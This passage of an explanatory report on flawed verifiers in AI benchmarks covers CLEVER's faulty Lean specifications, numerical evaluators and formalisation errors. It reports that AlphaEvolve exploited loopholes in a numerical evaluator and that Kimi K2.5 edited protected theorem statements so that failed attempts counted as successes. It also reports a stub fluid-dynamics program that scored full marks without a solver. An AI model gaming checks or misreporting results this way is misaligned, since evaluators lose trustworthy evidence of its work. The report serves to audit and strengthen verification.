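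Agreement between agents exposed other defects. Three models produced foreign-currency figures that matched one another to the last bit but differed from the reference, which used a scale factor that the specification never defined. In an industrial control task, three models produced identical logs that ran one cycle ahead of the reference, and the reference contradicted the specification's worked example. Repeated runs of one model can also expose defects. Claude Opus 5 failed the same two of 31 drawing operations at all five reasoning-effort settings. Errors in the verifier caused both failures, and all five runs scored 31 after it was repaired.

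Agents can agree and still be wrong, as the three similar but wrong extrapolations in Naskręcki's analysis showed. In another case that Liu and colleagues investigated, four models agreed on an area, but the reference gave a different value and was correct. The shape's outline crossed itself. The program that generated the reference repaired the outline before measuring it, while the grading program did not. Identical wrong answers are therefore a good reason to inspect the specification, the data and the grading code, but they don't show where the fault is.

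The ratio of 24 to two is weak evidence of how common each kind of defect is. People investigate a surprising failure but usually not a pass, so false positives are probably harder to find.

### A full score for a program with no solver

The more serious of the two false positives was in a fluid dynamics task. Such a program normally divides space into a grid and solves equations on it, but the specification included the exact formulas for the test flows. One submission, only 134 lines long, evaluated those formulas without using a grid. It also always reported zero for the divergence, which measures whether fluid appears or disappears at a point and should be zero in these flows.

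This submission did not pass every check at first, only because it used the wrong name for one output. When Liu and colleagues corrected the name and changed nothing else, it passed them all, but the full score didn't show that the program could solve anything.

In a fluid dynamics task, the verifier used the divergence reported by the program instead of calculating it from the submitted flow. Liu and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim that the scores on this task showed that models had written genuine solvers. The three strongest models had written them, but the task hadn't required it. In a chip layout task, by contrast, the verifier recalculated the wire length from the layout.

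The other false positive came from a pass mark of 90%. Getting 12 of 13 circuit designs right was enough for full marks, so a circuit passed despite a proven counterexample. Some allowance for error is reasonable when comparing measurements, but one counterexample shows that a circuit is wrong. Similarly, a set of 120 barcodes is invalid if even one of its 7,140 pairs is too close.

### Rounding and coarse sampling

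Numerical evaluators also have weaknesses. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary program search, to 67 mathematical problems. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, they describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited loopholes in the evaluation. In their first experiment, it could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. The system always produced highly irregular functions that exploited the estimate to get impossibly high scores.

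Sampling leaves gaps that a candidate can exploit. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

f(x) = 0.1 − sin²(10πx)

equals 0.1 at every one of those points and −0.9 halfway between them, so it passes. Few functions chosen at random would fit the gaps so neatly, but a search guided by the score can find them. A finer grid helps, and Georgiev and colleagues used one to recheck some of their polynomials after the search had finished.

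It is safer to restrict the candidates so that a finite number of checks is enough. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now limit their first problem to step functions, which are constant on intervals of a fixed width. The integral in that problem compares a function with a shifted copy of itself. For a step function, the integral changes linearly as the shift moves between consecutive multiples of the width, so its lowest value occurs at one of those multiples or at an end of the range. The evaluator can check all of these points.

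Rounding can also hide an error. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so a computer evaluates 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ as 0 instead of 1. Evaluating a polynomial can cause the same error, because polynomials often contain large terms that nearly cancel. Rational arithmetic avoids rounding by storing each fraction as two whole numbers, but it runs more slowly. Georgiev and colleagues tried both floating-point and rational verifiers on one problem, and on a related problem about packing spheres they had to use extended precision and rational arithmetic. A search can use the floating-point verifier for guidance as long as the rational one checks any result that matters.

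Sometimes a numerical search can only get close to an exact solution. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. In such problems the computed spheres may overlap very slightly, so Georgiev and colleagues rely on a mathematical argument that a small enough error can be removed entirely. For another problem, spreading points evenly over a sphere, they accepted errors below 10⁻⁸ without such an argument, and they call those results candidates. The barcode problem has no such errors because edit distances are whole numbers.

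### Eighty wrong specifications in CLEVER

Exact checking doesn't help if the verifier checks the wrong condition. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 small programming problems in the proof language Lean. Each problem has a description in words and a reference specification that a person wrote in Lean. The agent writes its own specification from the description and proves that it is equivalent to the reference. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference.

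*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) found that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong, even though Lean checks both proofs used in scoring. Four entries were infeasible because of their fixed parts, including one that required a proof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about number sequences. Another 13 descriptions had a second defensible reading that the reference excluded.

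| What the reference got wrong | Effect |
|---|---|
| It shifts letters the wrong way in an encryption task | Accepts a program that decrypts |
| It picks the smallest prime instead of the largest | Rejects correct programs |
| It requires the divisor to be positive, where it should assume so | No program can satisfy it when the divisor is zero |
| It states a yes-or-no condition in one direction only | Accepts a program that always outputs "YES" |

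More than half of the flawed references (48) express the logic incorrectly in Lean. The most common mistake, shown in the third row of the table, is using "and" where the author meant "if … then". Missing parentheses caused another 12 errors. Lean reads P ∧ Q → R as "if P and Q, then R", which is automatically true whenever P is false. If the author meant "P, and if Q then R", the Lean version no longer requires P to be true.

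The errors came to light because the agents could report more than success or failure. An agent could say that a mistake made the task impossible and give an argument or counterexample, or say that the two specifications were different but both reasonable. In the first run, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 proved equivalence for 59 entries. It blamed the reference in 66 cases, its own specification in nine and both in one, reported two reasonable readings in 22, and ran out of time in four. A pass-only score would have counted the other 102 entries as the agent's failures.

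Two other agents, running GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, together identified the reference as faulty in 77 of 81 flawed entries (the 80 above and one with a faulty helper function). They also flagged eight of the 80 sound entries, five of which had two defensible readings. Sosso and colleagues sent the full audit to the CLEVER team, who reviewed and accepted every finding and are correcting the benchmark for its next release. Their acceptance is stronger evidence than agreement among the three agents, because models can misread an entry in the same way.

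Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the flawed references. Claude still proved a program correct against the reference in 34 of the 81 flawed entries. Claude could see the reference when it wrote the program, so it could satisfy the reference even where the reference misstated the task.

The equivalence test has a flaw as well. For a program f and input x, let P(f, x) mean that f meets the agent's specification on x, and let Q(f, x) mean the same for the reference. CLEVER asks for a proof that

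∀f: (∀x: P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x: Q(f, x))

or in words, that any program meeting one specification on every input also meets the other. If no program can meet either of them, both sides are false for every f and the equivalence holds, however different P and Q are. Claude proved two such empty equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring a program that satisfies each one.

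The flaws greatly affect the scores. By CLEVER's standard, the three agents each completed between 35 and 56 of the 161 entries in the main runs. If proofs against the agent's own specifications also count, Claude completed 151 of the 157 feasible entries. This higher count depends on Claude's judgement that its specifications were valid, although Sosso and colleagues inspected its work and found its arguments reliable.

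### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement it is given, but not that the statement means what people intended. For example, an agent could define the distance between barcodes as the number of positions where they differ and prove a maximum for that distance. Lean would correctly accept the proof, even though the theorem would be about a different problem.

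An agent can also change the statement it is supposed to prove. In early CLEVER runs, Kimi K2.5 often edited protected parts of the file, for example by adding an assumption to the theorem. Some of these edits turned failed attempts into reported successes, so Sosso and colleagues made the harness restore the original text.

*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how often formal statements fail to capture what their source says. The researchers' coding agent translated part of a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations into Lean. A language model then judged whether each Lean statement implied the textbook's version, and marked it divergent if it did not. The researchers also judged two projects by other teams. Lean accepts the code of all three projects, apart from a few unfinished proofs.

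| Project | Statements judged | Divergent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMath (by Meek and colleagues) | 95 | 42% |
| M2F | 1,864 | 25% |
| RepoProver | 1,438 | 18% |

The researchers found three recurring patterns in the divergent OpenMath statements they inspected. The most common was an incomplete translation. For instance, one textbook definition introduces three related quantities, but the Lean version defines only one.

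Other statements had extra assumptions, which can make a theorem easier to prove but less useful because it covers fewer methods. In one statement, the agent had added an invertibility condition that the textbook does not require.

The agent also narrowed the range of cases. The textbook states one result for n × n matrices of any size, but the agent proved seven theorems, for n = 1 to 7. Even if all seven are correct, they don't establish the general result. Yeung's project had a similar problem when a summary presented a valid proof for one collection of symmetries as if it covered them all.

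The rates in the table are approximate. Two of the researchers regraded 20 OpenMath statements and agreed with the model on all ten it had passed and eight of the ten it had marked as divergent. If the same proportions held across the project, the true divergence rate would be about a third instead of 42%. Both errors involved a Lean convention. The textbook calls a matrix stable if some constant limits the size of all its powers, while the Lean definition takes the constant as an input, which the model wrongly counted as an extra assumption. The M2F figure is harder to interpret because nearly all the "source" statements were descriptions generated by M2F.

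Meek and colleagues also had one model translate the Lean statements back into ordinary language and another compare the results with the source. This gave similar overall rates of 40%, 26% and 19%. The two methods agreed on 73% to 78% of individual statements, but much of this agreement could arise by chance. For RepoProver they agreed on 78%, while two judges that marked 18% and 19% of statements at random would agree on about 70%. A person who knows both Lean and the subject still has to read any statement that matters. People did this for the 44 sequence conjectures that DeepMind's agent proved, but Adamczewski used the existing translations for his 147 without further review.

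### How to test a verifier

A sound audit starts with correct answers obtained independently of the verifier, such as published values or small cases worked out by hand. If the verifier relies on a reference program, answers generated by that program cannot expose its errors. The correct answers should also vary in form, since a verifier may reject those written in a form its author did not expect.

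The audit also needs deliberately invalid candidates, preferably ones that break a single condition by a small margin. In the barcode problem, there are only four ways for two words of the same length to be fewer than three edits apart, so a few pairs cover them all. The last row is a valid pair at exactly the minimum distance, included to catch a verifier that is too strict.

| Pair | Relation | Correct verdict | Verdict from counting differing positions |
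|---|---|---|---|
| 0123, 0123 | same word | reject | reject |
| 0123, 0120 | one substitution | reject | reject |
| 0123, 0100 | two substitutions | reject | reject |
| 0123, 1230 | one deletion and one insertion | reject | accept |
| 0123, 0000 | three substitutions | accept | accept |

The faulty checker gets four of the five pairs right, so an audit without the fourth pair would miss the error.

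A second verifier gives more protection if it represents the problem differently. For a problem about overlapping triangles, Georgiev and colleagues calculated the total area with a geometry library and also estimated it by sampling points. For the barcodes, the first verifier could calculate edit distances with the table shown earlier. The second could list every string within one edit of each word, including the word itself, and reject the set if any string appears on two lists. Two words share such a string exactly when they are at most two edits apart. The pair 0123 and 1230 fails because deleting the 0 from either word gives 123. A six-letter word has at most 47 strings on its list, so 120 words produce at most 5,640 entries.

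This second method also tests whether a damaged barcode can be traced to a single original, since a string on two lists could have come from either barcode. The two programs should share as little code as possible, unlike the paired verifiers in Zhang's *The Endless Exam*, which use the same code to read answers. Even separate programs can be based on the same misunderstanding of the problem, so the test pairs have to come from the problem's definition or from someone who has not seen either program.
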